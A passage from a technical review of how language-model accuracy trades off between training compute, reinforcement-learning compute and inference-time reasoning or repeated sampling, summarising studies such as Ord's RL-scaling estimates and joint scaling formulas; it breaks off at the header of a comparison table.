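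In other recent results, the effect of more reasoning depends on the model. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed models seven images from inside a physical apparatus and asked which hidden controls someone had operated at each of six steps. On 200 questions, going from low to high effort raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5% to 8.0%. The effect also varied by type of question. GPT-6.1 Sol went from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums and from 70% to 50% on patterns of stress in a transparent material, though each of these figures is based on ten questions. Lin and colleagues suggest that more reasoning makes a model consider more details of an image without ensuring that it interprets them correctly.

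Longer reasoning cannot make up for information a model failed to extract from its input. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 visual tasks, such as counting objects and following paths. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to xhigh increased its cost per question nearly a hundredfold and its accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 was no more accurate at 31 times the cost. The paper attributes the failures to models not picking out the right details in the image.

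More effort can also improve one skill while weakening another. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that high effort raised the overall scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. All six models got worse at handling conflict, by 0.3 to 11.7 points. Models gave in only at high effort in 66 comparisons, and only at the default setting in 37.

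### Do larger models need fewer tokens?

A larger model uses more compute per token, but it could make up some of the difference by reasoning more briefly. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, using five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They chose four simple tasks whose difficulty they could control through the input length n, such as adding n numbers or checking whether n brackets match. For each task, they used 12 lengths between 2 and 500, with 100 examples per length.

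For a given model, accuracy fell exponentially with length:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · exp(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the accuracy at length zero, and p∞ is the level that accuracy approaches on very long inputs. Accuracy falls more slowly when the constant ν is larger, so a larger ν means a more capable model. On addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. It grew roughly as N^0.69, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the model's size multiplies the length it can handle by about 1.6.

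Reasoning length followed a power law in n. Among correct answers, neither the constant nor the exponent changed systematically with model size. Larger models could solve longer problems, but they generated about as many tokens as smaller models on problems that both could solve. Since compute per token is proportional to N, the 70-billion-parameter model uses about 47 times as much compute per answer on those problems as the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

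These fits allow a rough comparison with repeated sampling. The table shows how many attempts the small model needs to match a single attempt by the large model, assuming that p₀ is 100%, p∞ is zero, attempts are independent and equally long, and a perfect checker recognises a correct sum.

| Numbers to add | 1.5B, one attempt | 70B, one attempt | Attempts the 1.5B model needs | Its compute relative to the 70B model's |
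|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 87% | 13 | 0.3 times |
| 100 | 2.3% | 76% | 62 | 1.3 times |
| 200 | 0.05% | 58% | 1,700 | 36 times |

Under these assumptions, the small model needs less compute on short sums but far more on long ones, because its chance of success per attempt falls much faster as the sums get longer.

The finding about reasoning length may apply only to this family. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek fine-tuned these models on answers written by the much larger R1, with about 800,000 examples for the Qwen-based ones, rather than applying reinforcement learning to them directly. Models of different sizes may write at similar length because they were all trained on R1's answers.

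*When2Think* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for another open family, Olmo-3. On a school-arithmetic benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter models tended to use more tokens than the 32-billion ones and were much less accurate. The two studies may disagree partly because Laber and colleagues counted tokens only in correct answers, whereas an average over all answers also includes long failed attempts, which are more common in a weak model. Either way, an answer from the 32-billion model takes less compute only if the 7-billion model writes more than 4.6 times as many tokens.

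## Reinforcement learning compute and thinking time

Models learn to use long reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning (RL), so the amount of compute a developer uses for RL affects both how well a model reasons and how much inference compute it can make use of. The first public evidence on this relationship was a pair of charts from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's two charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model. Two scatter plots show o1's accuracy on AIME with a single answer per problem (pass@1) rising with compute, one for training compute and the other for inference compute. The compute axes are logarithmic and unnumbered, and the points in each plot lie close to a straight line.

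The training axis probably shows only RL compute. OpenAI describes it as "more reinforcement learning (train-time compute)", and a similar chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, also suggests this. On that chart, the earliest version of o1 scores about 25% on AIME with one ten-thousandth of o3's compute. Epoch AI argues that a model with so little total training would probably be hopeless at AIME. If the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would also have to have trained many versions of o1 that had barely begun pretraining.

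This affects any exchange rate taken from the charts. Suppose RL ends up using 1% as much compute as pretraining. Increasing RL compute a hundredfold to reach that level adds only about 1% to total training compute, so if the left panel's axis showed total training compute, its data would fall on an almost vertical line.

OpenAI has not published how much of o1's training compute went to RL, and estimates for comparable models vary widely. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, or about 20% of its pretraining compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) gives 100,000 chip-hours for the closely related R1-Zero, or 3.75% of pretraining. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1%, but Nvidia had first trained it on reasoning written by other models.

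### Why two panels do not give the surface

Each panel plots accuracy against one of the two budgets. OpenAI does not state how long the models in the left panel thought, or how much RL the model in the right panel had received. Thinking time may also have changed across the left panel, because models often write longer answers as RL proceeds.

Even two perfectly controlled slices would fit many different surfaces. Suppose the slices cross at an accuracy of 70%, and let r and i count tenfold increases in RL and inference compute from that point. One possible surface, for the range where accuracy stays between 0% and 100%, is

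accuracy = 70 + 15r + 30i + c·r·i

The left panel shows the points with i = 0 and the right panel those with r = 0. The last term is zero in both cases, so c does not affect either panel. Cutting RL compute tenfold (r = −1) and raising inference compute tenfold (i = 1) gives an accuracy of 85 − c. If c is 0, the score rises to 85%, because the extra thinking more than makes up for the reduced training. If c is 20, the score falls to 65%, because the less trained model gains only 10 points from the extra thinking.

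### Ord's estimate

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Toby Ord, 2025) compares the slopes of the two panels. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord finds the same rise from 20% to 80% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME, and a similar one for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Other combinations of model and benchmark level off earlier or rise more slowly. Because the RL line is about half as steep, Ord concludes that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain, or a 10,000-fold increase instead of a hundredfold one.

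The calculation is easiest to follow in odds. Going from one third correct to two thirds changes the odds from 1:2 to 2:1, a factor of 4. Going from 20% to 80% changes them from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. If each hundredfold increase in RL multiplies the odds by 4, a factor of 16 takes two such increases, or 10,000 times as much RL. Extending a straight line through the percentages instead gives about 4,000 times. The estimate is therefore accurate to an order of magnitude at best, even if Ord has read the charts correctly.

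Ord uses the o3 launch chart as a check. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increases by three orders of magnitude for o1 and one more for o3. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, a rate at which going from 20% to 80% would take about 7,000 times the compute. The agreement is good, but the chart comes from the same company and uses another version of the same test. It also combines results from two models, so any other improvement OpenAI made between them adds to the apparent effect of RL compute.

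If Ord is right, ten times as much RL compute raises scores about as much as √10, or 3.2, times as much inference compute. OpenAI's charts of score against tokens fit this. OpenAI says o3 had ten times o1's training compute, and in the charts o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3. On SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. The comparison with GPT-5 is weaker evidence because the tenfold increase in RL compute from o3 to GPT-5 is an assumption.

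The steep inference slope also flattens eventually. At its highest setting, o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with one answer per problem and 83% with a vote among 64 answers. That is a gain of about 5 points per tenfold increase in inference compute, compared with the 30 points Ord reads from the right panel.

Although accuracy rises slowly with RL compute, scaling RL was worthwhile at first because it started from such a small base. Raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds only 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5 (from 1 + 1 to 1 + 10), and the next one by about 9. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In October 2025, Ord concluded that scaling RL without greatly increasing total training compute would soon no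 longer be possible.

Ord links the shallow slope to how little a model learns from each RL attempt, which yields less than one ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. But a constant disadvantage would only shift the curve to the right. The slope would be lower only if RL became less efficient as it proceeded. Commenters on the essay suggested that efficiency falls because attempts get longer. In DeepSeek's published training curve, answers grow from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If accuracy also rises by a fixed number of points per tenfold increase in steps, each tenfold increase in compute adds half as many points as it would if attempts stayed the same length.

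### Better answers and longer answers

RL can make a model more accurate at a given length of reasoning, and it can also teach the model to reason for longer. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) estimates how much each effect contributes to the gains. It compares Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Ord assumes was the model Anthropic started from.

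Ord draws a trend line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different output lengths and uses it to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would score with answers as long as the older model's. The difference between that estimate and the older model's score is the gain from RL at fixed length. The rest of the improvement, up to Sonnet 3.7's best score, comes from longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at fixed length, in points | Gain from longer reasoning, in points | Share from longer reasoning |
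|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers. The trend line therefore rises about 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, the 6-point gain at fixed length equals the gain from roughly doubling the tokens.

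Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier suggested an even split. They measured the effect of RL by comparing Sonnet 3.7, with its thinking switched off, to the older model. However, Sonnet 3.7 still wrote about twice as much as the older model in this mode, so some of the gain they credited to RL came from its longer output.

Ord's method may understate the share of the gain that comes from longer reasoning. Anthropic may have improved other things besides the RL between the two models, which would inflate the gain at fixed length. The straight trend line is also doubtful on OTIS Mock AIME, where the older model scored near zero. Ord reports that longer reasoning still accounts for the larger share when an S-shaped curve is used instead.

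A more basic difficulty is that the split depends on the order of the two changes. Ord adds RL first, at the old answer length, and then adds length. Suppose someone instead started by giving the older model 30 times as many tokens, and it could not use them. Length would then have contributed nothing, and the RL that followed would be credited with all 34 points on MATH. The 28 points need both the training and the tokens, like the c·r·i term in the surface above. Ord's figures show that users must pay for long answers to get most of the benefit, but they don't show that long answers would provide that benefit without RL.

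### Can more thinking replace RL?

Commenters pressed this point using Grok 4. Ord's estimate seems to imply that if Grok 4 had 10,000 times as much RL as an early version, the early version could match it by thinking 100 times as long. They doubted this, because RL also raises the level at which extra inference stops helping. Ord replied that the essay already counts this as a benefit of RL, and that users still have to use more tokens to get it. On that view, the 10,000-to-100 ratio compares two slopes in the middle of their range and does not imply that a less trained model can reach every score.

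METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gives some support to the commenters. It sees some reason to think that new models make their largest difference at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for high spending. A task that takes a person twice as long may simply need about twice as much compute. Returns become poor only when a model works near the limit of its ability, and Redwood expects more capable models to reach that limit at longer tasks. The post illustrates this idea with a chart of invented data, so the idea is a hypothesis.

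Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) test repeated sampling more directly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared it with the untrained model at up to 1,024 attempts per question. On BoxNet, a task the untrained model rarely solved, RL raised accuracy on one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage at 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On the 2024 AIME, RL improved accuracy on one attempt but lowered coverage at 1,024. With a perfect verifier and enough attempts, the untrained model would therefore do better than the trained one on AIME but worse on BoxNet.

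The team attributes both results to changes in how often the model picks each strategy. For example, if the model tries exhaustive search 5% of the time, 1,024 attempts will almost certainly solve a question that only exhaustive search can solve. If RL on other problems cuts that rate to 0.01%, the same number of attempts will solve the question only about 10% of the time. When RL makes a strategy more common, questions that need it become more likely to be solved. Coverage can therefore rise or fall even if the model learns no new strategies.

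Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies the models used on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from each model. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. On one programming question, the untrained model used three strategies and the trained model used only one. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a strategy that the untrained model had not used on that question. Some of these strategies may have been rare in the untrained model rather than absent, because the comparison included only 16 of its answers per question.

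These results concern many separate attempts rather than one long chain of reasoning, so they don't settle the Grok example. They do show that the answer can differ between tasks for the same pair of models.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the estimate. It accepts that more inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve, but argues that the evidence on RL is thin because the slopes were read from a few points on charts without numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of total training cost, and better algorithms and training tasks have probably steepened the RL curve since. If the RL slope doubled and the inference slope stayed the same, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold, its square root, and the two kinds of compute would be equally effective.

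Epoch AI also disputes that high inference costs will last, because the price of a given level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. This decline affects what users pay more than it affects the exchange rate between training and inference compute. Part of it comes from better training, which lets later models reach the same score with fewer tokens.

### Measured RL curves

Published RL runs make it possible to check how steep the curve is and where it ends. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on such runs, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They trained it on mathematics problems, held back 1,000 others from the same collection, and tested it on those every 100 steps, with 16 answers per problem. The curve they fitted is

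R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the average share of correct answers and C is RL compute. R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling the score approaches, and C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain. B controls how abruptly the score rises. In one comparison, the team's recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of about 2. If the same formula described Ord's climb from 20% to 80% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, with a starting score of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, B would be about 0.3.

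| RL compute, relative to C_mid | Share of total gain, B = 2 | Share of total gain, B = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.01% | 20% |
| 1/2 | 20% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 55% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 80% |

With B = 2, the model goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain with a fourfold increase in compute. This curve is far steeper than OpenAI's, but it levels off sooner. ScaleRL's fitted ceiling on the held-out problems was 61%, and more compute under the same conditions would not take the model past it. A single RL run on a fixed set of problems therefore does not have to follow Ord's slope. OpenAI may have kept its line straight for longer by adding harder problems or improving its methods.

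The team used the formula and the first 50,000 chip-hours of its longest run to forecast the score at 100,000 chip-hours, and the run closely followed the forecast. The fits exclude roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours of each run, when progress was less regular.

Epoch AI's reply cites this study to support its claim that a better algorithm can more than double the slope. The data do show large differences between recipes, but the recipes also had different ceilings. Computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling of an earlier recipe from 52% to 61%. The choice of training objective also mattered. Some recipes that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. A single ratio between RL and inference compute cannot describe curves that differ in this way.

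Two results relevant to the commenters' objection show that the ceiling on a model's performance under RL depends on both the length of its practice attempts and its size. Raising the limit on answer length in training from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the ceiling, but it slowed early progress because longer attempts took more compute and the model needed time to learn to use them. A larger mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters also had a much higher ceiling. It overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute, although a larger model usually takes more pretraining compute.

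Cheng and colleagues tested whether such ceilings can be detected in advance. They fitted both the S-shaped formula and a straight line on a logarithmic axis to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two fits were almost identical over those first 200 steps. Afterwards, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and code flattened and followed the S-curve, even though a straight line had fitted its earlier results very well. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

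Microsoft AI (2026) reports log-linear progress over thousands of RL steps for a newer model, MAI-Thinking-1, on AIME 2025 and a set of hard programming problems. Cheng and colleagues cite a similar result for Meta's Muse Spark. These results show that RL can keep helping for a long time, but as with earlier models, the number of steps doesn't measure compute if the attempts get longer.

### Thinking for longer than in training

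RL training normally limits how much a model can think per problem, but a user may later allow more. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that stop improving at the largest amount of compute they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it, an ability he calls compute extrapolation. For example, if training allowed at most 100,000 tokens per problem, only a model with this ability would improve further when given a million.

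Tillman sets the boundary, N, so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that use at most N FLOP each. The maximum would be a poor boundary because one unusually long training task would raise it without teaching the model much. If nearly all tasks use 10¹⁷ FLOP and a single one uses 10²¹, N stays at 10¹⁷ as long as that task uses no more than 1% of total training compute.

Two numbers describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which its performance stops rising. The slope compares its progress beyond N with its earlier progress. To find the slope, fit a curve f to the model's performance below N, extend it to a larger amount of compute F, and solve for p:

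performance at F = f(N) + p · [f(F) − f(N)]

Suppose the fitted curve gives 50% at N and rises by 10 points per tenfold increase, so it predicts 60% at 10N. If the model scores 55% there, it has made half the predicted gain, so p = 0.5. If it scores 58% at 100N, where the curve predicts 70%, p = 0.4. If the score never rises after that, the ceiling is 100. The value of p depends on the choice of f. An S-curve might predict only 57% at 10N, in which case a score of 55% would give p ≈ 0.7.

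Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could not extrapolate, and that developers began to master this ability only in the past year, perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders cannot easily check this because they don't know how much compute a closed model used per task in training. Even if accuracy rises with inference compute, the model may not be extrapolating, since every point on the curve may use less compute per task than training did.

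*e3* (2025) found that most existing reasoning models did not keep improving beyond the token budget they had trained with. It recommends training a model to explore within a single answer by proposing a solution, checking it, refining it and testing other hypotheses before it commits. A model that has learned this cycle can repeat it when it has more tokens. The plateau of s1-32B after six forced continuations is consistent with the *e3* finding, although s1-32B learned by imitation and not through RL.

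If a model cannot extrapolate, no amount of thinking beyond N makes up for missing training. The developer has to allow longer attempts during RL, as Khatri and colleagues did when they raised the limit to 32,000 tokens. An attempt that fills this limit takes at least 2.3 times as much compute as one that fills the previous limit. If a model can extrapolate, the developer can train it on shorter attempts and let users decide how much longer it thinks. Tillman expects this to work best in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can easily recognise partial progress.

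## Formulas fitted to both budgets

Most of the curves so far vary one budget and hold the other fixed. A few teams have fitted formulas that include both training compute and the number of answers, k, using models whose training compute they knew. In these formulas, extra inference compute means more independent answers, and the score is coverage.

### Training compute and a single answer

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, report 130 training runs at Apple, with models of 40 million to 17.6 billion parameters. Three quarters of the training text came from the web, 15% was code and 10% was mathematical reasoning. The team tested the models on twelve benchmarks, including science questions, trivia, school arithmetic (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). For the main fits they kept to about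 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla rule, so that training compute C determines both the size of the model and the amount of data. With one answer per question, they found

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, the logarithm is natural, and A and α are positive constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The quantity −log Q is 2.3 when 10% of answers are correct, 0.69 at 50% and 0 at 100%. Each tenfold increase in training compute divides it by 10^α. If α were 0.2, the divisor would be 1.58, and accuracy would rise from 10% to 23%, from 50% to 65% or from 90% to 94%, depending on where the model started. The curve is therefore S-shaped on a logarithmic axis, and it is steepest at 37%.

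Guessing earns points on a multiple-choice test, so the team first rescaled those scores to make guessing count as 0%. If guessing gives 25%, a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 60%.

To test the formula, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across the twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. The usual two-stage alternative uses one formula to predict loss from compute and another to predict accuracy from loss. In a separate comparison, two versions of that method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. The two-stage versions often fitted the smaller models better, but errors from the first stage carried over into the second.

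*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above chance because those scores were too noisy to fit. They also trained a second set of models on web text alone, and those models stayed at chance on code and mathematics over the same range of compute. The fitted constants therefore depend on the mixture of training data as well as on the benchmark.

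### Adding the number of answers

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the one-answer formula into a straight line, log(−log Q) = log A − α log C. On HumanEval, Krajewski and colleagues found that for any one model, log(−log Q) also falls along a nearly straight line as log k grows, and that the line is steeper for models with more training compute. Their joint formula describes both patterns:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C · log k

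Q is now coverage with k answers. In the first formula, α is positive because C^α is in the denominator, but here α must be negative for training to help. The term β log k is the effect of drawing more answers. The last term, the cross term, makes the effect of each budget depend on the other.

For a single model, C is constant, so the formula reduces to the one Brown and colleagues fitted to repeated sampling, coverage ≈ exp(−s · k^(−a)), with a = −(β + δ log C). A negative δ means that a grows with training compute. In the Pythia results on MATH, a also grows, by about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in training compute.

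If δ were zero, coverage would depend only on C^α · k^β, and the coverage curves of different models would be shifted copies of one another. The cross term measures how far coverage departs from that case.

The value of β means little on its own, because it is the slope in k for a model trained with one FLOP (log C = 0). The coefficients are easier to interpret when C is measured relative to a reference model.

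The team fitted the joint formula to HumanEval results from models trained with less than 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and at most 32 answers per problem. Its average error was 1.1 points on those results and 2.8 points on the held-out results, which used more training compute, more answers per problem, or both. An error of 2.8 points is between four and five of HumanEval's 164 problems. This is good evidence for the formula over a modest range, since the largest model used only about six times as much training compute as the cut-off.

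The theoretical support is weaker. Krajewski and colleagues use bounds on a single question's pass@k to motivate the formula in an appendix, but they treat the logarithm of a sum as if it were a sum of logarithms and then simplify the cross term further. They describe their claims as empirical and leave the mechanism unexplained.

### A worked example

The following coefficients are invented, although the last one resembles the Pythia figure. Let c be the base-10 logarithm of training compute relative to a reference model, and κ the base-10 logarithm of the number of answers:

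log₁₀(−ln Q) = −0.2c − 0.3κ − 0.05cκ

| Training compute | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (c = 0) | 37% | 61% | 78% |
| 10 times (c = 1) | 53% | 75% | 88% |
| 100 times (c = 2) | 67% | 85% | 94% |

With one answer each, ten times the training compute raises coverage from 37% to 53%. To reach 53% with more answers, the reference model needs 0.3κ = 0.2, which gives κ = 0.67 and k = 4.6. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, ten times the training compute produces a model √10, or about 3.2, times as large, so each of its answers takes 3.2 times as much compute. At this point on the surface, the reference model therefore matches the larger model with a tenth of the training compute and 4.6/3.2, or about 1.5, times the inference FLOP.

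The exchange rate gets worse at higher coverage. The reference model needs 68 answers to match ten from the better-trained model (an exchange rate of 2.2) and 1,000 to match a hundred (a rate of 3.2). Without the cross term, the rate would be 1.5 in all three cases.

The same formula predicts how accuracy changes when a developer trains larger models but keeps the inference budget fixed. A budget that allows ten answers from the reference model would give 61% accuracy. The same budget would allow only about three answers from the model with ten times the training compute, for 66% accuracy, and one from the model with a hundred times the training compute, for 67%. Most of the benefit of the extra training is lost because the larger models can generate fewer answers within the budget.

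A formula of this kind can't hold for all budgets. With these coefficients, the slope in κ is −0.3 − 0.05c, which reaches zero at c = −6. For a model with less than a millionth of the reference compute, the formula predicts that extra answers reduce coverage, which is impossible.

### Separate curves for each number of answers

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, took a more flexible approach. They chose a value of k, fitted coverage as a function of pretraining compute, and repeated the fit for other values from 1 to 10,000:

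−log(pass@k) = E₀(k) + C₀(k)/C^α(k)

All three coefficients may change with k. Coverage cannot exceed exp(−E₀), however much pretraining compute is used. The data came from testing eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. Each model was saved at several points during training, and the saved versions span about five orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

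On GSM8K, the floor fell from about 2 with one answer to almost zero with a hundred. The exponent α rose from 0.121 with one answer to 0.375 with 10,000, an average increase of 0.06 for each tenfold rise in k. Coverage with many answers therefore responds more strongly to training than the accuracy of a single answer does. Apple's cross term describes the same kind of interaction, but the exponents aren't directly comparable because Apple's formula has no floor.

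A floor of 2 would limit single-answer accuracy to about 14%, however much pretraining a model received. This limit must come from the Pythia models or the fit, not from GSM8K. Apple's held-out models, whose training data was one-tenth mathematical reasoning, used between about a third and twice as much compute as the largest Pythia model. The ratio of absolute to relative error in predicting their GSM8K scores implies that they scored near 58%.

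MATH still had a floor of about 0.45 with 10,000 answers per problem, which limits coverage to 64%. Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the higher floor as a sign that MATH is harder. The number is doubtful, since the constants from their earlier study of Pythia on MATH imply coverage above 80% for the 12-billion-parameter model with the same number of answers.

The experiment also used a temperature of 1.0 for every k. Lower temperatures suit single answers better, so this probably understates their accuracy and exaggerates the benefit of sampling.

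Schaeffer and colleagues tested the formula's forecasts by fitting it only to models with less compute and predicting the result for the largest one, trained with about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. For one answer or a hundred, the forecasts became reliable once the fit included a model with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The relative error then levelled off at about 10%. For 10,000 answers, the fit had to include a model with about a thirtieth of the target's compute.

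These errors are in −log(pass@k), so they can look large when coverage is high. If true coverage is 98%, a 100% error in −log(pass@k) changes the prediction only to 96%. If true coverage is 50%, a 10% error moves the prediction to 47% or 54%.

The team compared two other predictors. The first, which used parameters and training tokens separately, fitted the existing models more closely but didn't forecast the largest one much better. The second was the probability a model assigns to a worked solution supplied with the benchmark. It forecast about equally well, and its fitted constants stayed stable even when the fit included only models with about 1/100,000 of the target's compute.

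### Why sampling favours small, overtrained models

The formula with parameters and tokens also gives the price of dividing a training budget badly. With b for the exponent on parameters and g for the exponent on tokens, it is

−log(pass@k) = E₀ + N₀/N^b + D₀/D^g

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if a developer always chooses the best N and D for a training budget, this formula becomes the compute-only formula, with 1/α = 1/b + 1/g. If the developer instead makes the model r times the best size and changes the data to keep the same budget, the part above the floor grows by a factor of

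Φ(r) = (g · r^(−b) + b · r^g)/(b + g)

Small departures from the best size reduce performance only slightly. Suppose b = g = 0.4, which gives α = 0.2 as in the worked example. A model half the best size, trained on twice the data, has Φ = 1.04 and performs like an optimally sized model trained with 83% of the compute. At a tenth of the best size, Φ is 1.46 and the effective compute falls to 15%.

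But a model half the size can generate twice as many answers with the same inference compute. The table combines this penalty with the sampling terms from the worked example, again with invented coefficients and no floor. The inference budget is always the compute that the model of the best size uses for one answer. The last column assumes that the cross term depends on effective training compute.

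| Model size | Tokens per parameter | Answers | Coverage, 1 answer | Coverage, all answers, no cross term | Coverage, all answers, with cross term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for 1 answer | 20 | 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 1/2 | 80 | 2 | 35% | 43% | 43% |
| 1/5 | 500 | 5 | 30% | 47% | 46% |
| 1/10 | 2,000 | 10 | 23% | 48% | 45% |
| 1/100 | 200,000 | 100 | 4% | 44% | 23% |

Overtraining raises coverage at equal inference compute up to a point, though it lowers the accuracy of a single answer. Without the cross term, the formula puts the best model at about a tenth of the usual size. Adding the term raises this to about a fifth, because badly trained models benefit less from additional answers. The choice of formula therefore affects the recommendation, especially for very small models.

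### Choosing the model for a known sampling budget

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted formulas for this choice and trained models to test them. They call the method Train-to-Test scaling. It looks for the parameters N, training tokens D and answers k that give the best result under two limits:

6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

C_inf is inference compute per token of answer, so the budget allows k = C_inf/(2N) answers. Every candidate has the same training budget, unlike in the comparison by Snell and colleagues, and the question is how to divide that budget.

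The team modelled performance in two ways. Approach 1 adds a sampling term to the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the average over questions of −log of the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, rather than the loss on ordinary text. This gives hard questions more weight than −log of the benchmark's coverage does. For two questions with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, L is 2.65 with k = 1, whereas −log of the average accuracy is 1.37.

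Substituting the two limits shows why the best model gets smaller. With a fixed inference budget, the usual condition for the best size gains a term in k:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

The new term is the penalty for having fewer answers as the model grows. The left side must be larger to balance this term, so N must be smaller.

Approach 2 predicts coverage directly. To allow for differences in difficulty, Roberts and colleagues assume that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, and use the same integral as Schaeffer and Levi. The mean μ and concentration ν of the distribution depend on the model's predicted loss on a single answer:

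coverage = 1 − B(μν, (1 − μ)ν + k)/B(μν, (1 − μ)ν)

In this formula, B is the Beta function, not the constant in Approach 1. A higher ν means questions are more alike in difficulty. For large k, the unsolved share falls as k^(−μν), so training can change the slope of the coverage curve as well as its starting point. If ν stays at 1 while μ rises from 0.2 to 0.3, a tenfold increase in answers reduces the unsolved share to 50% of its previous value instead of 63%.

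The team fitted both approaches to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens. Of these, 85 came from an existing collection and 21 were new, heavily overtrained models. The eight tasks were predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), three sets of science questions and four simple synthetic tests. Under both approaches, the predicted best models were much smaller and trained on much more data than under the Chinchilla rule, and the difference was larger with Approach 2.

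To test the forecasts, Roberts and colleagues refitted both approaches to the 85 existing models and used them to predict the results of the overtrained ones. The relative error was 2.8% for Approach 1 and 8.4% for Approach 2. The gap probably overstates Approach 1's advantage if each error is measured in the quantity that approach predicts. For example, when L is 3, a 2.8% error is 0.084, which changes the corresponding probability by about 9%. Both approaches predicted somewhat better results than the overtrained models achieved, so the recommended amount of overtraining may be too high.

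### What the sampling budget does to the comparison

The most direct evidence comes from comparing trained models at equal budgets. With 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token for inference, the best overtrained model had higher coverage than the Chinchilla-optimal model on all eight tasks. The numbers of answers below come from the formula k = C_inf/(2N).

| Task | Overtrained model | Answers | Coverage | Chinchilla-optimal model | Answers | Coverage |
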